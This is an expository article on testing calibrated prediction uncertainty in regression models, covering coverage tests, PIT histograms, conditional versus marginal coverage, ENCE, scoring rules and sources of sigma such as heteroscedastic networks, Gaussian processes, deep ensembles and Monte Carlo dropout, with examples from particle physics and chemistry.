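If the predictive distributions are correct, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, because the outcome has probability p of falling below the value that the model gave it probability p of falling below. This holds for continuous distributions of any shape, so the PIT also works for skewed or heavy-tailed predictions. Lakatos's ranking of the true temperature among 50 forecasts is a coarse version of the same check.

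In a histogram with ten equal bins, each should hold 10% of the outcomes. A sigma half the right size gives a U shape, with 26% in each of the two end bins. If every prediction is one sigma too low, the histogram slopes, with 39% in the top bin and 1% in the bottom one.

Heavy tails are harder to recognise in a ten-bin histogram. The heavy-tailed model has 31% of its outcomes in the middle two bins and only 5.7% in each end bin, much like a model whose sigma is too large. Its excess of extreme errors lies at the outer edges of the end bins, beyond the 0.135% and 99.865% points, so it is visible in the three-sigma count but not in the histogram.

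Coverage at three fixed levels can be measured without bins, and each figure has an exact binomial margin of error. Choosing the levels in advance prevents a tester from reporting only the one at which a model looks best. However, the three figures don't show the direction of the errors, the size of the largest ones, or the coverage between the levels. With a few hundred cases, a good compromise is to report the three figures with the misses above and below each interval, and to plot the standardised errors.

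### Learned amplitudes in particle physics

Particle physicists have applied these diagnostics to neural networks that estimate scattering amplitudes, which determine how likely a particle collision is to have a given result. Simulations for the Large Hadron Collider need enormous numbers of amplitudes. Dubey, Bahl and colleagues (2026) note in *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* that a network takes microseconds to produce a value that can take minutes or hours to calculate. These networks are unusually easy to test because the calculation supplies true values with almost no noise. Dubey and colleagues used 600,000 test points, so chance has little effect on the overall coverage they measured.

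*Accurate Surrogate Amplitudes with Calibrated Uncertainties* (2024) sets out the standard check, which uses the pull. The pull is the prediction minus the true value, divided by sigma. It has the opposite sign to z, but this doesn't affect coverage. If the errors come from random noise and the network has learned the size of that noise, the pulls follow a standard normal distribution. The paper also describes the opposite extreme, in which sigma equals the size of each individual error, so every pull is exactly 1 or −1.

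Something close to this extreme occurs in practice. In *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2026) averaged the predictions of many networks and trained another network to learn the sigma of the average. On data without added noise, the pulls formed two peaks near 1 and −1 once the ensemble had about 100 members. One-sigma coverage means little for such a model, because it would be 100% if every pull were slightly smaller than 1 in size and 0%, Chebyshev's lower limit, if every pull were slightly larger.

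The same study found that small networks, with a single hidden layer of 32 units and about 777,000 training examples, overestimated the amplitude at 55% of the points, and by large factors where amplitudes were highest. Training ten times longer did not help, and neither did averaging an ensemble, because all its members had the same upward bias. With three layers of 128 units, the share of overestimated points fell to 50.15%.

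Such a bias can be almost invisible in coverage figures, because a network that learns sigma from its errors counts the bias as part of their spread. If the bias equals the standard deviation of the remaining noise, the learned sigma is √2 times that standard deviation. Coverage is then 65.3%, 96.6% and 99.9%, fairly close to the normal figures, even though every prediction is shifted in the same direction. A pull histogram would reveal the bias because its centre would be 0.71 from zero.

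Pulls are a less reliable guide when the errors are not normal. Dubey and colleagues trained networks on collisions that produce a Z boson and a gluon. When they added normal noise of 1%, 2% or 5% to the training amplitudes, the calibration curve followed the diagonal. Without added noise, the remaining errors came from the network itself and had outliers and heavy tails. The model became clearly underconfident overall, and its sigma no longer marked a 68% interval.

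An alternative network in the study predicted 49 percentiles directly, without assuming a normal distribution. It was well calibrated except at nominal coverages below 30%, where empirical coverage levelled off at around 10% instead of falling to zero. The researchers traced this to small, independent fluctuations in the learned percentiles. Only a full calibration curve could have revealed the problem, because the one, two and three sigma levels all lie well above 30%.

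*How to Trust Learned Loop Amplitudes* (Bahl, Braun and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the non-normal errors. If a network's error is the sum of many independent contributions, the central limit theorem makes it approximately normal, but a problem with few input dimensions has few contributions. In a toy problem where networks learned to sum at most five numbers, sigma was too large when there were few numbers, and calibration improved as more were added.

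For such cases, the study replaces the pull with empirical coverage under the model's fitted distribution. For each input, the network outputs a centre, a scale and a value of ν, which define a Student's t distribution. The tester builds each interval from that distribution instead of the normal one and counts how many true values fall inside. An interval with 68.27% nominal coverage may extend 0.69 standard deviations for one input and 0.95 for another, so the count tests the whole predictive distribution, not just sigma.

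This approach worked well on a small dataset of 6,320 events in which two Higgs bosons are produced. The pulls had heavier tails than a normal distribution, and nearly all the fitted values of ν were between 1 and 10. Coverage was almost perfect under Student's t, poor under a normal distribution and only slightly better under a mixture of three normal distributions. A Student's t with ν of 2 or less has no finite standard deviation, so for any inputs with a fitted ν that low, a two-sigma interval is undefined, but a 95% interval can still be used.

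Switching to the more flexible Student's t distribution can correct the shape of the errors, but the network still has to learn their size. In a simpler calculation of the same process, the pulls were roughly normal but too narrow, and the switch did not correct the underconfidence. It also brought no benefit for a Z boson with several gluons.

Dubey and colleagues also plotted pulls separately for different ranges of the combined mass of the Z boson and gluon, in gigaelectronvolts (GeV). Most of the histogram for 343 to 381 GeV matched the standard normal curve, but the one for 113 to 152 GeV clearly did not. One-sigma coverage reached 100% below about 200 GeV and fell below 50% in parts of the range above 600 GeV. The model was underconfident overall, which hid its severe overconfidence in the rarest collisions.

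## Can a model pass without knowing where it is ignorant?

A model can pass the coverage test at all three sigma levels even if its intervals carry no information about which cases are hard. The argument that it can't usually goes like this:

1. On test data, about 68%, 95% and 99.7% of true values fell within one, two and three sigma of the prediction.
2. Future cases will resemble the test cases, so their true values will fall inside the intervals equally often.
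3. Each particular two-sigma interval therefore has about a 95% chance of containing its true value.
4. That is possible only if the model gives wide intervals to the cases where its errors tend to be large and narrow ones to the rest, so it must be able to tell them apart.

Chance limits how precisely a tester can measure the shares, and future inputs may differ from the test inputs. But the argument would fail even with unlimited test data and an unchanging world, because an average over all cases doesn't determine the chance in each one.

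### An average can be right when individual cases are wrong

The argument slips from marginal coverage to conditional coverage. If C(x) is the interval that the model gives to input x, and a case drawn at random has input X and true value Y, then

marginal coverage = P(Y ∈ C(X)) and conditional coverage at x = P(Y ∈ C(x) | X = x).

Marginal coverage averages over inputs and outcomes, while conditional coverage fixes the input and averages only over outcomes. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. If 4% of patients are under 25, the ranges could be wrong for all of them and still be right for 95% of patients overall, as long as they are right for 99% of the others.

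In a less extreme example, half of the cases are easy, with normal errors of standard deviation 1, and half are hard, with a standard deviation of 3. One model can't tell them apart and gives every case the same interval. Another gives each case its correct two-sigma interval.

| Half-width of the interval | Coverage, easy cases | Coverage, hard cases | Overall coverage | Average half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
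| 5.07 for every case | nearly 100% | 90.9% | 95.45% | 5.07 |
| 2 for easy cases, 6 for hard ones | 95.45% | 95.45% | 95.45% | 4.00 |

Both models have exactly the right marginal coverage, but the constant intervals miss 9.1% of the hard cases, twice the intended share, and almost none of the easy ones. The varying intervals are also 21% narrower on average.

Testing at three levels instead of one would catch some models that give every case the same intervals, but not all of them. A constant half-width of 5.07 at two sigma means a sigma of 2.53, which gives coverage of 79.5% at one sigma and 99.4% at three. A few hundred cases would reveal this heavy-tailed pattern, which the previous section described. However, a model that outputs a full predictive distribution could use half-widths of 1.76, 5.07 and 8.35 for every case. Its coverage would be correct at all three levels, even though its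 one-sigma intervals would contain 92% of the easy outcomes and 44% of the hard ones.

In the extreme case, a forecaster can pass while ignoring the input altogether. Suppose noon temperatures over the year follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 °C and a standard deviation of 7 °C. A forecaster who states 10 °C with a sigma of 7 °C every day has the nominal coverage of 68.27%, 95.45% and 99.73% at one, two and three sigma. The standardised errors follow the normal curve and the PIT histogram is flat, so none of the diagnostics in the previous section would detect a fault.

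A good weather model with a sigma of 2 °C would get the same coverage at one, two and three sigma, but its two-sigma intervals would be 8 °C wide instead of 28 °C. On a hot day when the good model predicts 24 °C, the other forecaster's two-sigma interval ends at 24 °C, so it has only a 50% chance of containing the temperature.

Intervals of random width can pass too. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) proves this with an example in which every outcome comes from the standard normal distribution. The model predicts a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, centred on zero. Its width is the absolute value of another, independent draw from the standard normal. The ratio of two independent standard normal variables follows a Cauchy distribution, so the outcome divided by the width has exactly the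 distribution that the model assumes, and coverage is correct at every level. Yet a 68.27% interval has a 15% chance of containing the outcome when the distribution's width is 0.1, and an almost 100% chance when it is 2.

Levi and colleagues then showed the same thing with a trained network. They gave each of its predictions a random sigma between 1 and 10 and applied a standard correction, fitted to 6,000 separate cases. The calibration curve followed the diagonal almost perfectly, although the corrected sigmas were still unrelated to the true noise.

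Interval widths can even vary in the wrong direction. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, consider an input and an outcome that are independent standard normal variables, so knowing the input doesn't help predict the outcome. The smallest region of the plane that contains 90% of the points is a disc with a radius of about 2.15. A method that uses the vertical slice of this disc at each input as its interval has 90% marginal coverage, but its intervals are widest for the most common inputs, because the disc is tallest at its centre. Coverage is 97% at an input of 0, 56% at an input of 2, and zero beyond the edge of the disc.

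### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman proved that no useful method can guarantee 95% coverage at every input from finite data without assumptions about how outcomes depend on inputs. Suppose a method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α at almost every input, whatever the distribution of the data. Vovk showed that its prediction set must then be infinitely long, with a probability of at least 1 − α, at almost every input whose exact value has zero probability, as the values of any continuous measurement do.

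The proof relies on a change in the world that would almost never show up in the training data. Suppose a method trained on 1,000 cases always gives intervals at most 20 units long in some range of inputs. We can choose a part of that range so small that a new case has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling in it. About 99% of training sets will contain no case from that part.

A second world could differ from the first only inside the small range, where its outcomes are spread evenly over 2,000 units. In 99% of training sets, nothing distinguishes the two worlds, so the method still gives intervals at most 20 units long, which contain at most 1% of the outcomes in the small range. Even if its intervals contained every outcome there for the other 1% of training sets, its coverage in that range would be at most about 2% instead of 95%. The guarantee has to hold in both worlds, and the second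 world's outcomes could be spread over any distance, so no finite interval length is enough to ensure 95% coverage.

The theorem includes the qualifier "with a probability of at least 1 − α" because of an odd exception. With α at 5%, a method could ignore the data and return an interval containing every possible value 95% of the time and an empty interval the other 5%. It would have exactly 95% coverage at every input but be useless. Correct conditional coverage is therefore evidence that a model can recognise hard cases only if its intervals are also reasonably narrow.

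A weaker guarantee might still be valuable, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A model can provide this simply by widening every interval until at most 0.5% of all patients are missed, because a miss rate above 5% in a tenth of the patients would exceed that total. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better if the groups can be any set of inputs. With normal errors, moving from 95% to 99.5% coverage makes every interval 43% wider. Protecting every group down to 1% of patients would make the intervals 78% wider than at 95% coverage.

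The guarantee becomes practical when someone names the groups in advance, such as men under 25 and men from 25 to 35. Barber and colleagues also studied groups made up of all patients whose measurements fall within some distance of a given patient's. Whether the guarantee is practical for these groups depends on the number of measurements per patient relative to the number of training cases. In a slightly stronger form of the guarantee, n training cases are too few to improve on the trivial solution once each case has 2n + 1 or more measurements. For a model trained on 40 patients, that threshold is 81 measurements per patient, which a routine genetic test easily exceeds.

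Other exceptions need assumptions or special data. If the same input recurs often, a method can use only the past cases with that input. Vovk cites work that achieves conditional coverage under a linear model with normal errors. Lei and Wasserman show that conditional coverage approaches its target as the data grow, provided the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly with the input. This assumption rules out the second world in the proof, and it seems safe in weather forecasting, since two nearly identical days don't differ by hundreds of degrees.

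More recently, researchers have looked for conditions between the two extremes. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes one that uses a weighting function h(x). Each case scores 1 for a hit or 0 for a miss, minus the target coverage rate, and the average of these scores weighted by h(x) must be zero. If h is 1 for women and 0 for men, the condition requires correct coverage among women. Other choices of h can emphasise a region of inputs without a sharp boundary.

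The theorem limits what a method can guarantee, but a particular model might well have the right coverage at every input. No finite test can confirm this, because with continuous inputs each exact input usually occurs only once and yields a single hit or miss. Testers therefore have to group cases, and the choice of groups determines which faults they can find.

### Coverage by subgroup

The most direct check is to repeat the coverage count within each group of interest. In the two-noise example, a tester with 400 cases would have about 200 hard ones. The standard error of their two-sigma coverage would be 1.5 percentage points, so coverage of 90.9% would be about three standard errors too low. With ten groups of 40 cases each, the standard error rises to 3.3 points, and the same shortfall could easily be mistaken for chance. Testing many groups also produces false alarms, about one for every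 20 well-calibrated groups if each test uses a 95% confidence level.

Vovk ran this check on a spam filter that outputs a set of labels instead of an interval. The set should omit the correct label for only 5% of messages. Averaged over eight runs with 1,000 test messages each, the error rate was 5.75%. It was 6.70% among messages with few dollar signs and 2.86% among those with many. The gap between true labels was wider, with 3.64% for legitimate email and 9.06% for spam. Setting the filter's threshold separately for each label changed those two rates to 5.10% and 5.15%. Vovk suggests keeping at least about 100 cases in each such category.

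Checking coverage by subgroup can only reveal faults that affect some of the chosen groups more than others. Suppose the noise in the two-noise example depends on whether the day is stormy, but the tester splits the data by day of the week. Every group will be about half easy and half hard, and the constant intervals will show 95.45% coverage in all seven.

Choosing groups at random doesn't solve this. Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, considered the idea and rejected it for that study. A random group is unlikely to isolate a local fault, and if one does look bad, we learn little about why.

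### Errors compared with predictive sigma

Another approach groups cases by the model's own sigma. If a model states a sigma of 2 °C for some days and 4 °C for others, its typical errors should be about 2 °C on the first kind of day and 4 °C on the second. Levi and colleagues sort the test cases by predictive sigma and divide them into B bins of equal size. For each bin j they compute the root mean variance and the root mean squared error,

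RMV(j) = √(average of σ² in bin j) and RMSE(j) = √(average of (y − μ)² in bin j).

The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) is the average relative gap between them:

ENCE = (1/B) Σ |RMV(j) − RMSE(j)| / RMV(j).

This check catches the random sigmas that passed the coverage test, because errors in the bins with large sigmas are no bigger than elsewhere. It also catches opposite faults that cancel out in the overall coverage. Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, simulated normal errors that were 25% too large for cases with small sigmas and 20% too small for cases with large ones. The overall calibration curve still lay almost on the diagonal. If the two kinds of case are equally common, coverage is 68.2% at one sigma and 93.9% at two, which would usually pass a test on 400 cases. The ENCE would be about 22%, when ideally it would be zero.

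Levi and colleagues point out that a model gets a perfect score of zero on their measure, ENCE, if it gives every case the same sigma, equal to its overall error. In the two-noise example, a constant sigma of √5, the square root of the average variance, would get this score. They therefore also report the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the predictive sigmas divided by their mean. It is zero for constant sigmas and 0.5 for the correct sigmas of 1 and 3. But the coefficient measures only how much the sigmas vary, not whether they vary with the errors. Random sigmas spread evenly between 1 and 10 have a coefficient of 0.47.

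Even a perfect model rarely has an ENCE of zero on real test data. The RMSE in each bin varies by chance, and because the ENCE uses absolute deviations, these add up instead of cancelling. For normal errors and a correct sigma, chance alone gives an ENCE of roughly √(B/(πn)) for n cases in B bins, or about 9% for 400 cases in 10 bins. In *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, Pernot (2023) found an ENCE of 5% in simulations with perfect sigmas, 5,000 cases and 36 bins, and showed that it grows with the square root of the number of bins. A comparison of two models is therefore fair only if both use the same bins. Pernot recommends calculating the ENCE for several numbers of bins and extending the trend line back to zero bins, where it should be close to zero if the sigmas are right.

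A more serious limitation is that cases with the same sigma can be very different. Pernot calls agreement between sigma and error at each level of sigma *consistency*, and agreement for each kind of input *adaptivity*. Pernot tested both on 13,885 predictions of the energy needed to break a molecule into atoms. Overall, the average squared standardised error was 0.96, close to the ideal of 1. Pernot then split the predictions into 100 bins in three ways and counted the bins whose 95% confidence interval for this average included 1. For a perfectly calibrated model, about 95% of the bins should meet this test.

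| Predictions grouped by | Share of bins consistent with correct sigmas |
|---|---|
| Predictive sigma | 86% |
| Molecular mass | 60% |
| Share of atoms other than carbon and hydrogen | 62% |

Sorting by sigma revealed only small problems. Sorting by mass showed that sigmas were about 1.4 times too large for many of the lighter molecules and had a slight tendency to be too small for heavy ones. Bins based on sigma mixed light and heavy molecules, so the two faults partly cancelled. Most validation studies in chemistry and materials science use only errors and sigmas, so they can't detect this. Bench and colleagues likewise found that checks by size of sigma and by kind of input gave practical information that overall measures missed.

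Small test sets severely limit these checks. Pernot advises at least 100 cases per bin for a reasonable confidence interval, and 1,000 if the standardised errors have heavy tails. A test set of 400 cases allows perhaps four bins, which is enough to reveal a broad fault but not one confined to a rare kind of case.

### Do wider intervals go with larger errors?

Interval width can also be correlated with error directly, without bins, based on the assumption that a model that recognises its hard cases will have its widest intervals where its errors are largest. A common choice is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the sigmas with the order of the absolute errors and equals 1 when they match exactly.

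Even when every sigma is exactly right, the rank correlation between sigma and error size is well below 1, because sigma describes the typical size of an error, not the size of any particular one. In the two-noise example, an easy case picked at random has a larger error than a hard one about 20% of the time. Rasmussen and colleagues simulated normal errors with exactly correct sigmas and found a rank correlation of 0.55 over a wide range of sigmas. When the largest sigma was three times the smallest, which they consider more realistic for chemical data, the correlation fell to 0.31.

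Without a reference value, researchers have drawn conflicting conclusions from similar correlations. Rasmussen and colleagues cite one study that took correlations between 0.2 and 0.65 as evidence that the ranking was a useful guide to error, and another that took 0.52 as a warning against relying on it. They suggest drawing random errors from a model's own predictive sigmas to simulate the correlation it should reach. They tried this on random forests predicting how a molecule divides between a fatty solvent and water. The forest trained on 150,000 molecules had a correlation of 0.14, compared with 0.21 in the simulation. For the one trained on 100 molecules, the figures were 0.11 and 0.19. Both forests fell well short of their simulated values, but by much less than they fell short of 1.

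Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, advise against rank correlation and prefer a measure called AUSE. To compute it, the tester removes cases in order of sigma, largest first, and recalculates the average error of the rest after each removal. If the sigmas are informative, the average falls. AUSE is the area between the curve of these averages and the ideal curve, which comes from removing the cases with the largest actual errors first. AUSE also needs a reference value. On simulated data, the true distribution had an AUSE of 0.23 when the noise varied with the input and 0.59 when it was constant, since constant noise gives no reason to remove one case before another.

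Both measures depend only on the order of the sigmas, so multiplying every sigma by ten would make the intervals ten times as wide but leave the measures unchanged. The measures are useful for deciding which predictions a person should review first, but they don't show whether a two-sigma interval contains 95% of outcomes.

### Sharpness and scoring rules

The forecaster who ignores the weather differs from the good model mainly in sharpness. Sharpness is easy to measure but useless on its own, since anyone can state a sigma of zero. A *scoring rule* assesses sharpness and calibration together by giving each forecast a number that depends on the predictive distribution and the outcome. For the rules below, lower scores are better. A rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true distribution, so there is no incentive to overstate or understate sigma. Haußmann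 and colleagues describe proper scoring rules as a more complete check than coverage, because these rules penalise wrong centres, wrong spreads and needless width together.

The *log score*, also called the negative log-likelihood, is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome. For a normal predictive distribution it is

−ln p(y) = ln σ + z²/2 + ½ ln(2π).

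The first term penalises a large sigma, and the second penalises a large standardised error. Because z is squared, one error of 10 sigma adds 50 to the total, so a few extreme cases can dominate the average.

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) is less sensitive to them. It measures the squared distance between the forecast's cumulative distribution F and a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

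CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1[t ≥ y])² dt.

For a normal distribution this becomes

CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where φ is the standard normal density. The CRPS has the same units as the outcome, and for a forecast with no spread it equals the absolute error.

The *Winkler score* applies to a single interval from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − α:

W = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval),

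where the distance is zero if y is inside. The factor 2/α makes the rule proper. Moving both ends outward by a small distance d adds 2d to the width. It also saves (2/α)d whenever the outcome is a miss. The cost and the average saving are equal when the miss rate is α, so intervals gain from widening if they miss too often and from narrowing if they miss too rarely.

If the forecast is again 14 °C and the temperature reaches 19 °C, a sigma of 2 °C gives a z of 2.5 and a two-sigma interval that ends 1 °C too low. The interval's Winkler score is 8 + (2/0.0455) × 1, or 52. A sigma of 4 °C would have scored better by all three rules.

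| Stated sigma | Two-sigma interval | Log score | CRPS | Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 10 to 18 °C | 4.74 | 3.88 °C | 52.0 °C |
| 4 °C | 6 to 22 °C | 3.09 | 3.15 °C | 16.0 °C |

On a day that reached 15 °C, the sigma of 2 °C would have scored better on all three, so only the average over many days is informative. The forecaster who ignores the weather averages a CRPS of 3.95 °C and the good model 1.13 °C, although their coverage is identical.

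A model can still score well despite poor coverage, because the rules also reward accurate predictions. Suppose model A's errors have a standard deviation of 1 °C but it states a sigma of 0.7 °C, while model B's errors have a standard deviation of 2 °C and it correctly states a sigma of 2 °C.

| Model | Two-sigma coverage | Average log score | Average CRPS | Average Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
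| A, accurate but overconfident | 83.8% | 1.58 | 0.58 °C | 6.0 °C |
| B, less accurate but calibrated | 95.45% | 2.11 | 1.13 °C | 9.5 °C |

Model A wins on every score even though its two-sigma intervals miss more than three times as many outcomes as they should, because its smaller errors outweigh the penalty for overconfidence. This is consistent with the scoring rules being proper, since Model A would score even better if it stated its true sigma of 1 °C. Rasmussen and colleagues warn that a more accurate model can have the better log score even if its sigmas are completely random.

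They add that a log score means little on its own, partly because it depends on the units. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, adds 0.59 to every score. So they again simulate the score a model would get if its sigmas were right. The random forest trained on 100 molecules scored 1.73, against a simulated 1.46, and the one trained on 150,000 scored 1.11, against 1.09. The larger gap suggests that the stated sigmas fitted the errors less well when training data were scarce.

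To separate knowledge of hard cases from accuracy, a tester can score the same predictions twice, once with the model's own sigmas and once with a single constant sigma chosen on separate data. Any difference in score then comes from the sigmas. In the two-noise example, the correct sigmas of 1 and 3 have an average log score of 1.97 and the best constant sigma has 2.22, where lower is better. If a model's varying sigmas clearly beat the constant one, they contain information about where its errors are large. A tie is harder to interpret, because it would also occur if the noise were the same everywhere.

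## Where does a small model's sigma come from, and why is it often too small?

A sigma that varies from case to case usually comes from a network that outputs both a prediction μ and a variance σ², with both trained on the same data. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, notes that the data contain a correct value for the prediction but none for the variance. Training can only estimate σ² from the network's errors on the training data. When training examples are scarce, those errors are smaller than the network's errors on new data, so sigma is often too small.

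### Learning sigma from errors

Nix and Weigend proposed networks of this kind in 1994, according to *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022). Training minimises the average over all cases of

½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²),

which is the log score without its constant.

Suppose many cases share one input, and let S be their average squared error. The average loss at that input is ½ log σ² + S/(2σ²), and its derivative with respect to σ² is

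(σ² − S)/(2σ⁴).

The derivative is negative when σ² is below S and positive when σ² is above it, so the loss is lowest at σ² = S. The best variance is therefore the expected squared error at that input, whatever causes the error. If m is the true average outcome there, then

S = Var(y) + (m − μ)².

The first term is the noise variance and the second is the squared bias of the prediction. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 °C and the predictions are 1.5 °C too low, the best sigma is √(4 + 2.25), or 2.5 °C. Coverage would stay close to nominal, as it did for the biased amplitude networks described earlier.

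A model with few parameters and ample data can therefore have accurate sigmas and poor predictions. The forecaster who states 10 °C with a sigma of 7 °C every day is an extreme case, with only two parameters. About 4 of the variance of 49 is noise that a good weather model would also face, and the other 45 comes from ignoring the weather. The sigma is right on average because it includes both. It would be right for each kind of day only if the predicted variance could change with the input as the bias does.

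Training doesn't always reach the optimum. The derivative of the loss with respect to μ is (μ − y)/σ², so a large σ² weakens the correction to the prediction, and the network may learn a wide interval where it could have learned a better prediction. *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* (2023) found that a network fitted to a sine curve with only a weak penalty on its variance output raised the variance in one region instead of learning the curve there. With no penalty, it failed to learn the mean at all. It learned both the mean and the variance when the penalty on the variance was stronger than the one on the mean. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression* suggests checking for this problem by testing whether the predictions are at least as accurate as those of an equivalent network trained only to predict the mean.

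### What happens when the network fits the noise

With continuous measurements, each exact input usually occurs only once, so S is a single squared training error. A network with enough parameters can fit every training point exactly, including its noise, which makes all these errors zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to σ² is then 1/(2σ²), which is always positive and grows as σ² shrinks. Training therefore pushes the variance towards zero at an increasing rate, even though errors on new data still include the noise.

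Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, found that several versions of this training method work well only with held-out data to readjust the variance. Without such data, the variances shrank to almost nothing. Their own method trains the prediction network first, freezes it, and then fits the variance on held-out cases, whose noise the network has not fitted. *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023) instead adds penalties that limit how closely both outputs can follow the training data.

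Either remedy is harder to use with few examples. Setting aside 10 of 40 patients leaves only 30 for learning the prediction, and choosing the strength of a penalty also requires data that the network hasn't fitted.

### A worked case with 20 parameters and 100 points

Sigma can be too small even if the model is far from passing through every training point. For example, suppose a linear regression has 20 parameters and 100 training points, the true relationship is linear, and the noise is normal with variance v. If the model uses one sigma for all cases, the loss above is lowest when σ² equals the average squared training error.

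Least squares uses the 20 parameters to bring the predictions as close as possible to the 100 outcomes. In geometric terms, it removes the part of the noise that lies in a 20-dimensional space and leaves 80 dimensions in the residuals. With p parameters and n points, the expected average squared training error is therefore

v(1 − p/n) = 0.8v.

The noise that the fit removed from the residuals is now in the parameter estimates. A new case has its own noise, with variance v, plus the effect of the errors in those estimates, which averages vp/n over inputs like the training ones. The variance of the error on new data is therefore

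v(1 + p/n) = 1.2v.

The stated sigma is √(0.8/1.2) ≈ 0.816 times its correct size, so coverage at sigma level k is 2Φ(0.816k) − 1. Misses are more than twice as frequent as they should be at two sigma, and more than five times as frequent at three sigma.

Two textbook corrections remove most of the error. The first is to divide the sum of squared residuals by n − p instead of n, which gives an estimate s² that equals v on average. The second adds the uncertainty of the parameters, so that the predictive variance for an input x becomes

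s²(1 + xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x),

where X is the table of training inputs, with one row per case. The added term averages p/n over the training inputs and is larger for unusual ones, so the intervals widen where the data say less about the prediction.

| Variance used for the intervals | Average size | 1σ coverage | 2σ coverage | 3σ coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared training error | 0.8v | 58.6% | 89.8% | 98.6% |
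| After dividing by n − p | 1.0v | 63.9% | 93.2% | 99.4% |
| After also adding parameter uncertainty | 1.2v | 68.3% | 95.5% | 99.7% |

The table sets each variance equal to its average. But s² varies between training sets, which lowers coverage in the last row slightly, to 68.0%, 95.1% and 99.6%. Student's t distribution with 80 degrees of freedom corrects for this by widening the intervals to 1.01, 2.03 and 3.10 sigmas. Coverage averaged over possible training sets then exactly matches the nominal level at every input.

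These results assume a correct linear form, independent normal noise of constant variance and a fit without penalties. They also assume that the new inputs resemble the training inputs. If the new inputs are instead fresh draws from a multivariate normal distribution, the parameter errors add about 0.25v rather than 0.2v, and uncorrected coverage falls to 57.6%, 89.0% and 98.3%.

The shortfall depends on the ratio of parameters to training points, not on the number of parameters alone. With the same 20 parameters, uncorrected two-sigma coverage would be 95.4% for 10,000 points but only about 75% for 40.

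Neural networks have no correction this simple. For a network with a million weights and 40 training examples, n − p is negative, and the network's real flexibility depends on its penalties and how long it trains. Most methods therefore estimate the uncertainty in the fitted model by other means.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is the closest relative of the textbook correction. It starts from an assumption about how similar the outcomes at two inputs should be, in the form of a *kernel* k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. Training data then narrow the range of plausible functions. Haußmann and colleagues give the formulas for a new input x\*, with the average outcome set to zero for simplicity:

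μ = k\*ᵀ(K + vI)⁻¹y

σ² = k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ(K + vI)⁻¹k\* + v.

Here y lists the training outcomes, K holds the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs, k\* holds those between the new input and each training input, and I is the identity matrix. The variance is the uncertainty before any data, minus the reduction from the training data, plus the noise.

Suppose the function has a variance of 9 before any data, the noise variance is 4, and there is one training day. For a new day with the same input, σ² is 9 − 81/13 + 4, or 6.8, so sigma is 2.6 °C. Sigma is 3.4 °C for a day whose covariance with the training day is half as large, and 3.6 °C for an unrelated day.

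Leaving out the final v is an easy mistake, and it means using a confidence interval as a prediction interval. On the day with the same input, this would lower sigma to 1.7 °C and two-sigma coverage to about 80%.

Computing time is rarely a problem with a few hundred training points. The dependence on the kernel is a bigger problem for a small dataset. With so few points, the kernel's settings, such as how quickly similarity fades with distance, may remain uncertain, and a user who fits them and then treats them as known can again end up with a sigma that is too small.

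### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, typically five, with the same architecture and training data but different random initial weights. Each network outputs a prediction μᵢ and a variance σᵢ². The ensemble's prediction is the average of the μᵢ, and its variance is the average of the σᵢ² plus the variance of the μᵢ, as in the law of total variance.

If each network in an ensemble of five has fitted the noise, each σᵢ² is too small, and so is their average. The disagreement between the networks is added to that average and may or may not make up the difference.

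Disagreement can also miss the effect of limited data. *Position*, a paper by Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, argues that current estimates of model uncertainty are incomplete and points out that many methods capture only the randomness of training. For example, five copies of the linear regression above with different initial weights would all converge to the same least-squares solution, so their disagreement would be zero, although errors in the parameters add 0.2v to the true variance.

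Training each network on a different random resample of the data would reveal much of this missing uncertainty. Haußmann and colleagues describe a similar approach in particle physics, where the NNPDF collaboration trains networks on many replicas of its data to estimate how a proton's momentum is divided among its constituents. Resampling has a serious drawback for small datasets, because each network learns from less information. For example, drawing 40 times with replacement from a dataset of 40 patients selects only about 25 different patients.

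Another variant, the repulsive ensemble, adds a penalty when members become too similar. This keeps them from all converging to the same function, but the strength of the penalty affects sigma. Five small networks usually take little compute to train and run, so the added compute matters less than it would for a large model.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal signals to zero at each training step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on when making predictions. The user runs the same input through the network many times, with different signals set to zero each time, and combines the results as in an ensemble.

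The method needs only one trained network, but the spread of its predictions depends directly on the dropout rate. Suppose dropout applies only to the last hidden layer, removes each signal with probability r, and scales up the remaining signals by 1/(1 − r) to keep the average unchanged. If signal j contributes aⱼ to the prediction, the variance between runs is

(r/(1 − r)) Σ aⱼ².

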